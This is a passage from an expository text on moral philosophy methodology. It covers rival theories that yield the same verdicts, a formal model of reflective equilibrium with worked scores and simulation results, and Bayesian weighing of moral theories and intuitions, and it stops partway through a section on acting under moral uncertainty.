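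That reply works better for Parfit's theories than for Maya's ranking. People have an ordinary idea of things going well, but "worse relative to Maya now" is a technical phrase that we have so far used only to reproduce the duty. Dreier seems right about this ranking unless someone gives the phrase a further meaning. Portmore does this by ranking outcomes by which one the agent has better reasons to prefer. Maya should then prefer the outcome in which she keeps her promise and the other two break theirs. The duty doesn't imply this, because she could return the van because she must and still think it would have been better if fewer people had broken their word. A tester could ask people whether that attitude makes sense, but their answers would be judgments about preferences, not verdicts on acts.

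Some philosophers draw the bolder conclusion that the recipe makes everyone a consequentialist. Campbell Brown compares this to hiring someone to paint your red house blue and finding that they have built a blue copy next door, leaving your own house red. Portmore adds that if copying a theory converted its supporters, the opposite recipe would make us all Kantians as well.

### Explanations and general intuitions

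If the theories do differ, one of them may explain the verdicts better. So far, Maya's breaking one promise ranks as worse, relative to her, than two other people breaking theirs only because the duty forbids her to break hers. Paul Hurley calls such a ranking an explanatory "fifth wheel". In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Baumann mentions Portmore's reply that we could reach the ranking independently by adjusting our judgments about outcomes and acts to each other. To do that, we would need some judgments about the ranking that don't simply repeat the duty. In Maya's case these are hard to find, since most people would presumably say that two broken promises are worse than one.

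The copy also seems to give Maya the wrong motive. S. F. Emet makes this objection about killing. In the copy, the reason I may not kill one person to stop someone else from killing several is that my own killings are far worse relative to me. Emet calls this "moral fastidiousness" and thinks a Kantian can better explain the prohibition by the victim's dignity. Similarly, it seems more natural to say that Maya owes the owner the van than that a broken promise on her own record is especially bad.

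Consequentialists often appeal to the intuition that it is always permissible to do what leads to the best outcome. They say that the copy keeps this idea along with the commonsense verdicts. Mark Schroeder objects that the idea is attractive when "best" has its ordinary meaning. In that sense, the best outcome is presumably the one with a single broken promise, so the intuition implies that Maya may keep the van, which the copy forbids. The copy satisfies the intuition only if "best" means "best relative to Maya now", and it is much less obvious that one may always do what is best in that sense. Dreier compares this relative sense to the sense in which a chess move is good relative to one player and bad relative to the opponent. The comparison clarifies the phrase, but chess players want to win, and we still need to know why Maya should care about her ranking.

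For Maya's promise, then, the duty gives the better explanation. Parfit's three theories are harder to separate. They share the same principles, and their basic claims are about equally simple, so simplicity doesn't favour any of them. The intuition about best outcomes doesn't help either, because even rule consequentialism sometimes forbids the act with the best outcome. It also doesn't need a special ranking for each person, so it avoids the charge of fastidiousness. Baumann concludes that the theories very probably remain tied, though he hasn't examined every possible advantage.

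Some people may find one explanation intuitively right. Baumann dismisses this as "a bridge too far", because nobody could check the intuition against verdicts, and because others who have thought just as hard don't share it. This seems too quick, since people often have intuitions about reasons, such as that Maya must return the van because she promised the owner she would. A tester who accepts intuitions about acts needs some argument for excluding intuitions about reasons. But it would be fair to give them little weight where informed people disagree.

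### Whether the choice matters in practice

Under both theories, Maya should return the van, so she may not care which is true. Baumann accepts that such agreement between theories undermines a common defence of moral theory, namely that we need it to find out what to do. For practical purposes, we might just ask psychologists which theory is more effective at getting people to act rightly.

This assumes that the theories are complete. Real theories have gaps, and people use explanations to fill them. Suppose the van's owner dies before noon and leaves no heirs. If Maya's duty came from the owner's claim on her, we need to know whether the dead have claims. A rule consequentialist would ask which practice of keeping promises to the dead would make things go best. Two people who agreed about every earlier promise could now disagree. Once each theory has a settled verdict on the new case, someone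 can revise one theory to match the other's verdict, but Maya has to decide what to do before then.

### The sceptical argument

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true, and most of them think that we can know some of these truths. Parfit hoped that agreement between the best theories would support realism, since disagreement is a familiar reason to doubt it. Baumann (2022), in *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge*, argues that such agreement leads to a new problem, and adapts an argument from the philosophy of science:

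1. Even our best moral theories have rivals that give the same verdicts.
2. Some of these rivals are equally believable.
3. When two rival theories are equally believable, we should withhold belief from both.
4. We should therefore withhold belief from even our best moral theories.

Baumann thinks the first premise is easy to establish, because it doesn't require the rivals to be plausible. A realist can reject the second by pointing to a theory's other advantages, such as simplicity or a better explanation. Sceptics about science sometimes answer that these advantages have nothing to do with truth, but Baumann advises moral sceptics to avoid such a drastic claim. Science has many separate theories, so a sceptic about science has to find ties throughout it. A moral theory is supposed to cover all of morality, so a moral sceptic needs only one unbreakable tie between the best theories.

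Nobody has yet shown that there is one. Maya's ranking gives the same verdicts as the duty but is less believable, so the recipe alone doesn't support the second premise. Parfit's theories are better candidates, if his argument works and they are the best theories. Baumann acknowledges that his case depends on this.

A realist who rejects the third premise can say that one explanation is true even if we can never find out which. This is plausible for some questions. The number of stars is either odd or even, whether or not anyone can count them. Baumann replies that stars are far away and our instruments are limited, while nothing comparable hides the reasons why everyday acts are wrong, so it would be strange if we could never discover them. Realists then need to explain our ignorance, but they can do so if verdicts are our only evidence, because that evidence can't distinguish between explanations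 that imply the same verdicts.

Realists can also give up the explanations and keep the verdicts. We would know that Maya must return the van without knowing why. Baumann calls this position "constructive deonticism", after a similar view of science on which we should believe only what a theory implies about things we can observe. Philosophers usually count that view of science as anti-realist, so he doubts that most moral realists would be satisfied with the moral version. But realists who accepted it would still have moral knowledge, and the sceptical argument gives no reason to doubt the verdicts.

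Baumann also argues that agreement between rival theories shouldn't make us more confident in a verdict, since at most one of the theories is true and support from false theories is worthless. This isn't right in general. Suppose you give each of Parfit's three theories a 30% chance of being true. If all three imply that Maya must return the van, that verdict has at least a 90% chance of being true, compared with at least 30% if only one implies it. Baumann's warning does apply when philosophers have revised the theories to fit the verdict, because the theories' agreement then adds no evidence for it.

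### What to report

A tester should first find out whether the two theories agree on every possible case or only on those collected so far. If they agree only on the collected cases, the tester should look for a new case on which they differ and ask people about it. If someone has shown that they agree on every possible case, further verdicts can't help choose between them, and the report should include the proof and its assumptions.

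Tied theories should get one score for fit, which belongs to the verdicts they share. A tester who only wants a moral model can stop there and use whichever theory is easiest to apply. Someone looking for a moral law should also list the competing explanations, give any reasons for preferring one, and keep those reasons out of the score. For Maya's promise, the entry might read:

The duty and the ranking both imply that Maya must return the van. They agree whenever she can keep every promise due now, because we built the ranking from the duty. When two of her promises conflict, the duty forbids both options and the ranking permits either. We prefer the duty's explanation because we found no reason to accept the ranking apart from the duty, but the verdicts we collected don't support this preference.

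## Revising judgments and principles together

Thomson first used her verdict on the bystander case to reject Foot's principle about killing and letting die. She later gave up the verdict and accepted a similar principle. Either change removes the conflict between verdict and principle. Someone who treats the judgments as fixed data can only change the principle, while reflective equilibrium allows either change.

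*Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel 2023) quotes Goodman's admission that this two-way adjustment looks circular. Goodman thought the circle was harmless because rules of inference and particular inferences justify each other when they agree.

Scientists also discard measurements that a good theory can't fit, preferably after finding a fault in the instrument, but they don't replace them with the theory's predictions and count those as successes. In reflective equilibrium, however, people can reverse a judgment because their theory implies the opposite.

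A close fit reached by revising judgments and principles together is poor evidence for a theory, because anyone can make any theory fit perfectly by changing every judgment that conflicts with it. A tester should keep a list of the original judgments, record each change and the reason for it, and score the revised theory against the original list and against new verdicts.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

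In a narrow reflective equilibrium, someone's principles agree with their judgments about the subject. In a wide one, both must also fit background theories, such as those about probability, human psychology or where moral judgments come from. Norman Daniels argued for the wide form in 1979.

The gambler's fallacy shows the difference between narrow and wide equilibrium. Many people feel that after five heads in a row, a fair coin is more likely to land tails. Someone could adopt this as a principle and find that it agrees with all their judgments about coins, which would be a narrow equilibrium. It would not be a wide one if they also accepted probability theory, which implies that earlier tosses don't affect the next one.

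New background knowledge can also bring a moral principle into conflict with people's judgments. Brun and colleagues describe an example from the philosopher Manuel Cordes. British law used to bar courts from trying anyone twice for the same crime. Then DNA testing made it possible to show that some acquitted defendants were guilty, and the rule began to conflict with people's judgments about what should happen to those defendants.

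A debunking argument, such as the argument that physical contact distorts verdicts on the footbridge case, can also serve as a background theory, but it needs independent support. If someone accepts a theory of bias mainly because it discredits judgments they dislike, adding it to the equilibrium gives their moral theory no further support.

### A formal model

Philosophers argued for decades about whether reflective equilibrium works, but they didn't state the method precisely enough to check. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) sets it out as rules that a computer can follow.

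Their model starts with a sentence pool, a fixed list of sentences about a topic and their negations. A fixed set of arguments determines which sentences imply which others. To model a wide equilibrium, one can include arguments that are valid only given the background theories.

A person's commitments are the sentences they accept from a given pool. They may have no view on some sentences. They can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but their commitments may contain less obvious contradictions. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool, and these sentences are called its principles. Its content is everything that follows from the principles, including the principles themselves. Any sentence in the pool can serve as a principle, even a verdict on a single case.

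The model scores a theory and a set of commitments on three measures. In the formulas, *N* is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting their negations.

Account measures how well the theory's content matches the current commitments. Add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but on which the person has no view. If the total is *a*, then

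account = 1 − (*a*/*N*)²

Systematicity rewards theories that derive a lot from a few principles. For a theory with *p* principles and *c* sentences in its content,

systematicity = 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)²

A theory with one principle therefore scores 1, and an empty theory scores 0 by definition.

Faithfulness measures how much of the starting point survives. If the person now denies or no longer holds *f* of their starting commitments, then

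faithfulness = 1 − (*f*/*N*)²

New commitments carry no penalty unless they contradict old ones. The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

score = *w*₁ × account + *w*₂ × systematicity + *w*₃ × faithfulness

All three measures are necessary. Without faithfulness, people could pick any simple theory and adopt whatever it implies. Without systematicity, they could stop at a consistent list of their judgments and call it a theory. Without account, the theory would have no connection to the judgments.

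The person begins with their starting commitments and chooses the theory that gives the highest score with them. They then hold that theory fixed, choose the commitments that give the highest score with it, and keep alternating between these two steps. If several options tie, they keep the current one if it is among them and otherwise pick one at random. The process stops when neither step changes anything. It always stops eventually, because every change after the first choice of theory raises the score and there are only finitely many combinations.

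The result is an end point, and it is also a global optimum if no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher. A full equilibrium is a global optimum in which the theory implies all the person's commitments and nothing else.

### A worked example

Case C in the paper uses bare symbols, but the moral sentences below fit its pattern.

| Label | Sentence | According to *s*₁ | According to *s*₂ |
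|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | You may never kill anyone or break a promise. | True | False |
| *s*₂ | When lives are at stake, you must do whatever leaves the fewest people dead. | False | True |
| *s*₃ | You may not break a promise to get an afternoon off. | True | No answer |
| *s*₄ | The surgeon in the transplant case may not operate. | True | False |
| *s*₅ | You may not poison a town's water supply. | True | True |
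| *s*₆ | The bystander may turn the trolley. | False | True |
| *s*₇ | If you can rescue either five drowning people or one, you must rescue the five. | No answer | True |

The person starts by accepting the five verdicts, *s*₃ to *s*₇, and has no view on the two general principles. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

The first step is to choose a theory. Neither general principle implies all five verdicts. Two theories tie for the highest score: one combines the fewest-deaths principle, *s*₂, with the promise verdict, *s*₃, and the other combines the rule against killing and promise-breaking, *s*₁, with the drowning verdict, *s*₇. Suppose the first is chosen at random. It contradicts the transplant verdict, which adds 1 to *a*. It also implies *s*₂ and the denial of *s*₁. The person has no view on either, so each adds 0.3. Account is therefore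 1 − (1.6/7)² = 0.948, systematicity is 1 − (1/7)² = 0.980, and the overall score is 0.970.

In step 2, the person revises their commitments to accept everything the theory implies, including that the surgeon may operate. Giving up the old transplant verdict lowers the score by 0.10/49 = 0.002 for faithfulness, while keeping it would lower the score by 0.35/49 = 0.007 for account. The score therefore rises to 0.987.

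In step 3, the person revises the theory by removing the promise verdict, but still accepts that verdict as a commitment. The theory now has one principle, which makes it more systematic and adds 0.55/49 = 0.011 to the score. It no longer implies the promise verdict, which subtracts 0.35/49 = 0.007. The score rises to 0.991.

The same simplification was available at step 1, where it would have lowered the account score by 0.030. The model squares the total mismatch, so an extra mismatch lowers the score more when there are others. By step 3, the person had removed the other mismatches by changing their commitments.

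In step 4, the person revises the commitments again by dropping the promise verdict. Account rises by the 0.007 it had lost. The number of abandoned starting commitments rises from one to two, so its square rises from 1 to 4, and faithfulness falls by 0.10 × 3/49 = 0.006. The net gain of 0.001 brings the score to 0.992.

Neither rule changes anything after that. The person's commitments now exactly match the implications of the fewest-deaths principle, and the result is a full equilibrium.

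The theory did not contradict the promise verdict. The person gave up the verdict because the theory implied no answer to the question, which seems a bad reason to stop believing that promises matter. The decision was also very close. With weights of 0.12 for faithfulness and 0.53 for systematicity, dropping the verdict would lose 0.36/49 and gain only 0.35/49, so the person would keep it.

Almost everyone accepts the transplant verdict, but the person gave it up even earlier because the model treats all commitments as equally firm. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say weights for individual commitments would be easy to add. If the transplant verdict counted for more than the trolley verdict, the tie at step 1 would break the other way. The person would then conclude that the surgeon may not operate and the bystander may not turn the trolley, and would have no view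 on whom to save from drowning.

### How often the process finds the best result

The end point isn't always a global optimum, because the person changes either the theory or the commitments at each step, never both. Suppose we swap the two larger weights in the example, so that account has 0.55 and systematicity 0.35. Removing the promise verdict from the theory at step 3 would now lower the score, so the process stops there at 0.991. Removing it from both the theory and the commitments would raise the score to 0.992, but neither rule allows both changes at once.

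Beisbart and colleagues ran the model 500 times on the seven sentences, with random starting commitments and the original weights. Of these runs, 95% ended at a global optimum, and 75% of those optima were full equilibria. They then did another 500 runs with the starting commitments from their four worked cases and random weights. Of these, 88% ended at a global optimum, and 65% of those optima were full equilibria. So about 71% of the first set of runs and 57% of the second ended in a full equilibrium.

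These results come from one small set of sentences with one pattern of implications. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) tested the model on 200 randomly generated patterns, each with six to nine sentences, not counting negations. The tests used 20 sets of starting commitments for each number of sentences and 36 combinations of weights.

They also tested three variations of the model, for a total of 576,000 set-ups. One variation leaves out the squares in the formulas. In another, the person can change their attitude to only one sentence at each step, which is closer to how people reason. The third makes both changes.

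| Version of the model | End points that are global optima | Global optima that the process can reach | End points that are full equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 49% | 9% |
| Without squares | 73% | 33% | 23% |
| One sentence at a time | 33% | 27% | 5% |
| One sentence at a time, without squares | 45% | 14% | 20% |

The original model still usually finds a global optimum, but full equilibria are much rarer than the first simulations suggested. Many of the 36 combinations give faithfulness a large weight, so people keep commitments that their theory doesn't imply. When the terms aren't squared, giving up such a commitment gains *w*₁/*N* in account and loses at most *w*₃/*N* in faithfulness, so every global optimum is a full equilibrium if account has the larger weight.

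The results for one sentence at a time are more worrying for anyone who hopes to use the method without a computer. Only a third of the end points in the squared version were global optima, and the share fell as the number of sentences grew. Real problems involve many more sentences. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) estimates that the philosopher Tanja Rechnitzer's application of reflective equilibrium to a precautionary principle would need more than 100. Since a person can accept, deny or have no view on each sentence, that gives at least 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) possible positions. Nobody can search them all, so a person who can find no further improvement may still be far from the best result.

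### Whether different people reach the same result

Freivogel used the model to test whether people who start from different judgments end up agreeing, a question Rawls had left open. The test covered 13,000 random patterns of implication among seven sentences, each with two random sets of starting commitments. The weights were 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77% led to only one, and for the rest the outcome depended on how the process broke ties. Freivogel then looked at the 2,444 pairs in which both starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium. Only 27% of these pairs reached the same one.

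People can disagree less without agreeing completely. Freivogel called two positions compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. Among pairs that reached full equilibria, 7% were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. Part of this rise comes from removing contradictions within positions, rather than from positions moving closer together. A position that contradicts itself counts as incompatible with every other position. Many of the random starting positions contradict themselves, but full equilibria never do. On a separate measure that compares positions sentence by sentence, average similarity rose only modestly, from 0.46 to 0.57.

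Agreement was greater when systematicity had more weight. With the weights from the worked example, 57% of the final pairs were compatible, compared with 23% when systematicity was weighted at only 0.10. Only a few theories are highly systematic, so people who value systematicity have fewer theories to settle on. That is a reason to expect agreement whether or not those theories are true, just as a penalty for complexity can lead two testers to the same mistake.

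Some critics fear that reflective equilibrium could justify anything. Freivogel tested this by starting from every possible non-empty set of commitments, 2,186 of them, in each of 30 patterns. Typically, about 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 different ones. The method therefore rules out most combinations of views but no single claim, because in all 30 patterns every sentence and its negation each belonged to some full equilibrium.

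The people in these simulations never talk to each other. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model and found it surprisingly hard for a community to settle on a few equilibria, even though each member was certain to reach one. In later work, which Brun and colleagues summarise, Baumgaertner and Lassiter let people see how others had classified the same examples and use this to break ties. The more connected people were, the more likely the group was to converge on one principle.

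Brun and colleagues also describe how Richard Lohse adapted the first model to Rawls's later political philosophy. Rawls hoped that citizens with different moral outlooks could accept the same conception of justice, each for their own reasons. In Lohse's simulations, such agreement was more likely when more of the outlooks implied the conception, so it depends largely on what people believe at the start.

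Folke Tersman suggests that if people who are as well informed and careful as you reject one of your judgments, you should stop treating it as a considered judgment and leave it out of the input. This removes some of the differences that lead people to different results. As Tersman admits, it also leaves fewer judgments with which to choose between theories, so ties become more common.

### Equilibrium as the most probable theory

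The philosopher Finnur Dellsén defines reflective equilibrium in terms of credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A theory is comprehensive if it answers every question that matters in the context. You are in equilibrium if your credences obey the laws of probability and you accept exactly what follows from the comprehensive theory you find most probable.

The three judgments about the drunk drivers conflict: the one who killed a child deserves more blame, the two differ only in luck, and luck can't affect blame. Suppose you are sure that exactly one of these judgments is false, and your credence that it is the first is 0.40, the second 0.35, and the third 0.25. Each judgment is then more likely true than false, with credences of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.75, but if you accept all three you contradict yourself. On Dellsén's definition, you should accept the most probable complete answer,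 which is that the first judgment is false and the other two are true.

This guarantees consistency and doesn't need weights for account, systematicity or faithfulness. It also means accepting that the drivers are equally to blame while thinking it 60% likely that they are not. That may be reasonable for someone who wants a single theory to work with, but it would be a mistake to bet on the theory as though it were probably true. Dellsén describes only the final state, so someone whose credences are incoherent still needs a method for revising them.

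### Rearranging prejudices

Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium seems to be only "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". If the method changes judgments only to make them fit together, a prejudice that fits well with the others will remain.

Beisbart and Brun (2024) reply in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* that people also have to revise judgments that conflict with background theories or that no systematic theory can accommodate. They accept that a theory must respect the starting judgments to some extent, because otherwise it would change the subject. For example, a theory that denied promises any moral force would hardly be a theory of promising. But respecting the judgments to that extent doesn't require changing as few of them as possible.

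The model supports the claim that people's views can change substantially. In the worked example, the person reversed one of five starting verdicts and dropped another. In one of Freivogel's patterns, 1,143 starting points led to only 22 full equilibria, so at least 1,121 starting points must have changed. These starting points were random sets of commitments, which are messier than most people's moral views, so real people might change less. The amount of change also depends on the weights, since a large enough weight for faithfulness will preserve almost all of the starting commitments.

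But Brandt's complaint still applies in another form. The person in the example gave up the verdicts about promises and transplants because they didn't fit a simple theory, and would have treated a prejudice the same way. The three measures don't distinguish prejudices from insights, which would require a background theory about where the judgments come from.

In 1974 Peter Singer criticised Rawls's comparison of moral theory with grammar because it lets us dismiss a judgment as a slip but never conclude that our moral sense itself is wrong. Beisbart and Brun respond by rejecting the comparison, since they don't think moral theory aims to describe a moral sense.

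In 2005 Singer objected that if the wide form lets people reject any intuition, it is no longer a distinctive method, because even someone who distrusts all verdicts on cases could claim to follow it. Beisbart and Brun reply that the method still excludes views that treat some moral claims as beyond revision. That restriction leaves a great deal open, but once someone has fixed the sentences, the arguments and the weights, the formal model yields definite recommendations that people can dispute.

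### Coherent but unreasonable starting points

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue that reaching reflective equilibrium isn't enough to justify a moral view, because someone could start from unreasonable judgments and end up with an unreasonable theory that fits them.

This can happen in the model. Suppose a man accepts the principle that only members of his own nation matter morally, along with everything in the sentence pool that follows from it and nothing else. His theory has one principle, so systematicity is 1. It implies all his commitments and nothing more, so account is 1. He hasn't changed his mind, so faithfulness is 1. His score is therefore 1 whatever the weights, and since no revision can improve on that, he starts in full equilibrium.

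Background theories may not help to correct someone who holds that foreigners don't matter morally. Biologists can show him that foreigners feel pain just as his neighbours do, but this contradicts his principle only if he also accepts that anyone who feels pain matters, which he denies. Psychologists might do better by showing that people everywhere favour their own group for reasons unrelated to the truth. He would then have a reason to distrust his principle, provided he accepts that beliefs formed this way deserve less trust.

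Beisbart and Brun think critics sometimes expect too much. No method can turn arbitrary judgments into sensible ones, and people can be justified in believing something false if their evidence supports it. This reply is fair when someone's evidence is misleading, but it is less convincing here, because the man's judgments may not be evidence of anything.

Their main answer is that coherence can increase the credibility of judgments but can't create it, so at least some judgments in the final equilibrium must have some credibility of their own. Similarly, the agreement of the witnesses who report the same licence plate would not be evidence if each had picked a number at random. On this view, the man's beliefs are unjustified if none of them has any independent credibility, however well they fit together.

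This answer concedes much of Kelly and McGrath's point. Two people can have equally coherent views, and whether either is justified then depends on something the three measures leave out. Beisbart and Brun leave the question of which judgments are credible to theories of perception, memory and intuition. They also assume, but do not show, that coherence can raise modest credibility far enough to justify a belief.

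They add that the method aims at understanding a subject through a theory, and that truth is only part of this. A simple theory can aid understanding even if it is less accurate than a complicated one. A tester who wants a useful moral model could accept that aim, but someone who wants to know whether the surgeon may operate still needs a reason to think that their initial verdicts tend to be true.

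### Whether the order of revisions matters

Tristram McPherson argued in a 2015 chapter that reflective equilibrium is irrelevant to the method of ethics. One of his objections, which Daniel Bonevac had also raised, is that the order in which people resolve conflicts among their judgments can affect the result. Two people with the same judgments may therefore reach different theories, and the method provides no way to tell who did it correctly.

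In the worked example, a random choice at step 1 determines whether the person concludes that the surgeon may operate. Both results are full equilibria with the same score, so further reflection under the same rules gives the person no reason to prefer one over the other.

In Freivogel's simulations, 23% of the starting points that led to a full equilibrium led to more than one. The share is probably higher for real people. The person in the original model compares every possible theory or set of commitments at each step, so only ties can produce different paths. Someone who revises one belief at a time must also choose which to revise first, and may reach a point where no single change helps but a combination would.

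Beisbart and Brun reply that any method for people with limited time will leave some choices open, and that two theories can be equally justified if our standards don't favour either. Physicists, for instance, have several rival interpretations of quantum mechanics, each better than the others in some respects. But a physicist can use quantum mechanics without choosing an interpretation, whereas the two equilibria in the example imply opposite conclusions about what the surgeon should do.

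A computer can follow every branch instead of picking one at random. If all the branches reach the same verdict on a case, the order of revision didn't matter for that verdict. In the example, both branches reach the verdict that you may not poison the water supply, but they differ on the surgeon and the trolley. A tester should report the first verdict as a result and the other two as unsettled. People working without a computer can partly guard against the effect of order by starting again from a different conflict and comparing the results.

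### Choosing the weights

The weights are the hardest part of the model to defend. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that one range of weights might be part of what reflective equilibrium is, that the right weights might vary with the topic, or that people might be free to choose their own. The last option makes the method very flexible, since someone who dislikes a result can look for weights that avoid it.

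The model can't determine which weights are right, but it can show how much the outcome depends on them. In the worked example, the person drops the promise verdict from the theory only if systematicity has more weight than account. They then drop it from their commitments only if account has more than three times the weight of faithfulness. Anyone who thinks it absurd to give up the verdict for these reasons has an argument against those weights.

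Beisbart and colleagues also proved that if several combinations of weights produce the same global optima, so does every combination between them. A tester who thinks the right weights fall within some triangle of possibilities can therefore test just its three corners. If the global optima are the same at all three, they are the same throughout the triangle.

Some numbers other than the weights are also arbitrary. Freivogel and Cacean point out that nobody has given a reason for squaring the mismatches. Removing the squares more than doubled the share of end points that were full equilibria. The penalty of 0.3 for sentences on which the person has no view could also have been different.

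The choice of sentences can matter even more. The rule against killing and promise-breaking forbids two different things but counts as one principle. Suppose we add another combined sentence to the pool: "When lives are at stake, do whatever leaves the fewest people dead, and otherwise keep your promises." A theory with this as its only principle would be perfectly systematic and would imply the promise verdict, so the person would have no reason to give that verdict up. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles out of the pool, but the model includes no criterion for which principles are complicated, so someone has to decide. A tester should settle the pool of sentences before running the model, then run it again with the combined principles split up to check whether the verdicts change.

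## Turning the comparison into degrees of belief and decisions

Ranking theories by score doesn't determine how confident anyone should be in the top-ranked one. Probability theory offers a standard procedure for setting that confidence. Someone who has to act also needs to know what to do when a theory they think is probably false implies that a great deal is at stake, and philosophers still disagree about that.

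### Bayes' rule for moral theories

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, treats moral theories as hypotheses and intuitions as data, an idea he credits to Hanson. A tester gives each theory a prior, which is its credence before the data come in. The theory's likelihood is the probability of getting exactly those data if the theory is true. For two theories, Bayes' rule says:

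credence in B / credence in A = (prior of B / prior of A) × (likelihood of B / likelihood of A)

In the earlier example, theory A misses four of 20 verdicts, while theory B adds four exceptions and misses none. The 16 verdicts on which they agree cancel out. Each of the other four has probability 1 − *e* if B is true and *e* if A is true, where *e* is the error rate. At an error rate of 10%, each favours B by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and all four together favour B by a factor of 9⁴ = 6,561. At 30%, the combined factor is only about 30.

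B has a lower prior than A because it is more complicated. Suppose each exception divides a theory's prior by 5, so that B's prior is 1/625 of A's. At an error rate of 10%, the odds on B are 6,561/625, or about 10.5 to 1. If A and B are the only candidates, the credence in B is about 91%. At an error rate of 30%, it is about 5%.

Dividing by 5 for each exception has the same effect as subtracting ln 5, or about 1.6 points, from the log-likelihood each time. A tester who does this should not also subtract Akaike's penalty, because that would penalise the same complexity twice.

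| Each exception divides the prior by | Credence in B at 10% error | Credence in B at 30% error | Credence in B at 10% error if the four verdicts count as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 65% | 36% |
| 5 | 91% | 5% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The data don't determine which row is right. According to Beckstead, priors come from background theories, general standards such as simplicity, and hunches. He thinks directly applying Bayes' rule to moral philosophy isn't yet practical, and recommends using it as a guide to informal judgment. A tester who does apply it directly should report the likelihood ratio separately, so that readers can combine it with their own priors.

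Suppose the tester thinks error rates of 10% and 30% are equally likely. Bayes' rule averages each theory's likelihood over the two rates, which gives B a credence of 81%. Averaging the two credences in B instead would wrongly give 48%. If B is true, the data contain no errors, which is about 150 times as probable at the lower rate, so B's perfect fit makes the lower rate more credible. A theorist could exploit this by adding exceptions until a theory fits all the data, and only a low prior for such theories keeps this from working.

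The figure of 91% also excludes the 14 theories between A and B, which have one, two or three of the exceptions. If the tester includes them and treats the exceptions as independent, each exception has a 64% chance of being correct. B is still the most probable of the 16 theories, but its credence is only 17%.

### What a likelihood means for an intuition

In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo compares an intuition to the result of a medical test. The evidence is that someone has the intuition that an act is wrong. The true positive rate is the probability of having that intuition if the act is wrong, and the false positive rate is the probability of having it if the act isn't wrong. If your initial credence that the act is wrong is 50%, and these rates are 90% and 10%, having the intuition should raise your credence to 90%.

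Using a single error rate assumes that people miss real wrongs as often as they condemn innocent acts. Suppose instead that people condemn all four of the acts A mispredicts, and that they would condemn each one half the time even if it were permissible, a false positive rate of 50%. If the true positive rate is still 90%, each verdict favours B by a factor of only 1.8, and credence in B falls from 91% to under 2%.

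A debunking argument can claim that an intuition's false positive rate is higher than assumed, or that its true positive rate is lower. In Yeo's example, raising the false positive rate from 10% to 50% lowers the credence from 90% to 64%, while lowering the true positive rate from 90% to 50% only lowers it to 83%. Showing that people would have an intuition even if it were false is therefore more damaging than showing that they might easily have lacked it if it were true. But a tester who already allowed for a bias when setting the error rate shouldn't lower their credence again when someone describes that bias.

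If the two rates are equal, the intuition is not evidence, and the credence stays at the prior. Gilbert Harman's argument about the burning cat applies here. If upbringing would produce the same judgment whether or not the act was wrong, no number of such judgments can favour one moral theory over another.

People can sensibly assign probabilities to moral theories even if, as many philosophers think, a true moral theory is necessarily true. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is 7. The digit couldn't have been different, but someone who hasn't worked it out can reasonably pay 10 cents for the bet. The example doesn't show how to choose probabilities in ethics, where nothing corresponds to the known frequencies of the digits.

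### Four intuitions from one source

Multiplying the four likelihood ratios assumes that errors in the four intuitions are independent. Beckstead compares intuitions that share a bias to a compass whose needle wavers around a direction other than north, so that taking more readings only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

If the same reaction to physical contact lies behind all four of the intuitions that A contradicts, they are either all correct or all mistaken, so they count as one piece of evidence. At an error rate of 10%, they then favour B by a factor of 9 instead of 6,561, and the credence in B is only 1.4%. A theory with one exception covering all four cases has a prior a fifth of A's, so the same factor of 9 raises its credence against A to 64%.

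Even a 1% chance that the intuitions share a source sharply lowers the likelihood ratio, to about 600, and the credence in B, to 49%. For A to be true, all four verdicts must be mistaken. The chance of four independent mistakes is only one in 10,000, but a 1% chance of a shared source with a 10% error rate adds a one in 1,000 chance that all four are wrong.

Collecting more variants of the same case therefore adds little. Beckstead concludes that a few counterexamples of one kind are weak evidence against a theory that otherwise does well. He has seen philosophers reject the doctrine of double effect mainly because of Thomson's loop case, and he thinks they did so too quickly.

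One objection is that a theory can't be more probable than its least probable implication, so a theory that contradicts an intuition from a process that is right 60% of the time can't deserve more than 40% credence. Beckstead answers that 60% is the right credence in the intuition only if there is no other evidence. Suppose two theories start out equally credible and the other data favour the first by 10 to 1. An intuition that favours the second by 60 to 40 reduces those odds to about 6.7 to 1. The first theory then deserves 87% credence, so the intuition is probably mistaken.

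A single counterexample can still be very damaging. Average utilitarianism implies that a world where everyone suffers terribly would become better if we added many people who suffer slightly less, because the average would rise. Beckstead considers this strong evidence against the theory. Its supporters were thinking about happy lives and never intended this result, and almost everyone is confident that adding miserable lives makes things worse.

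### Following the likeliest theory

Nora has promised to spend the morning helping a neighbour paint a fence. She learns that she could instead drive several patients to a clinic, which would do 20 units of good, while painting would do almost none. Under A, only the good she does matters, so A favours driving by 20. One of B's exceptions gives keeping a promise the same weight as 21 units of good, so B favours painting by 1. Nora has 91% credence in B and 9% in A.

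The simplest rule is My Favourite Theory, under which people should do what their most probable theory permits. By this rule, Nora should keep her promise. The rule's main advantage is that she doesn't have to compare A's units with B's. She also acts on a single view that she thinks is probably true.

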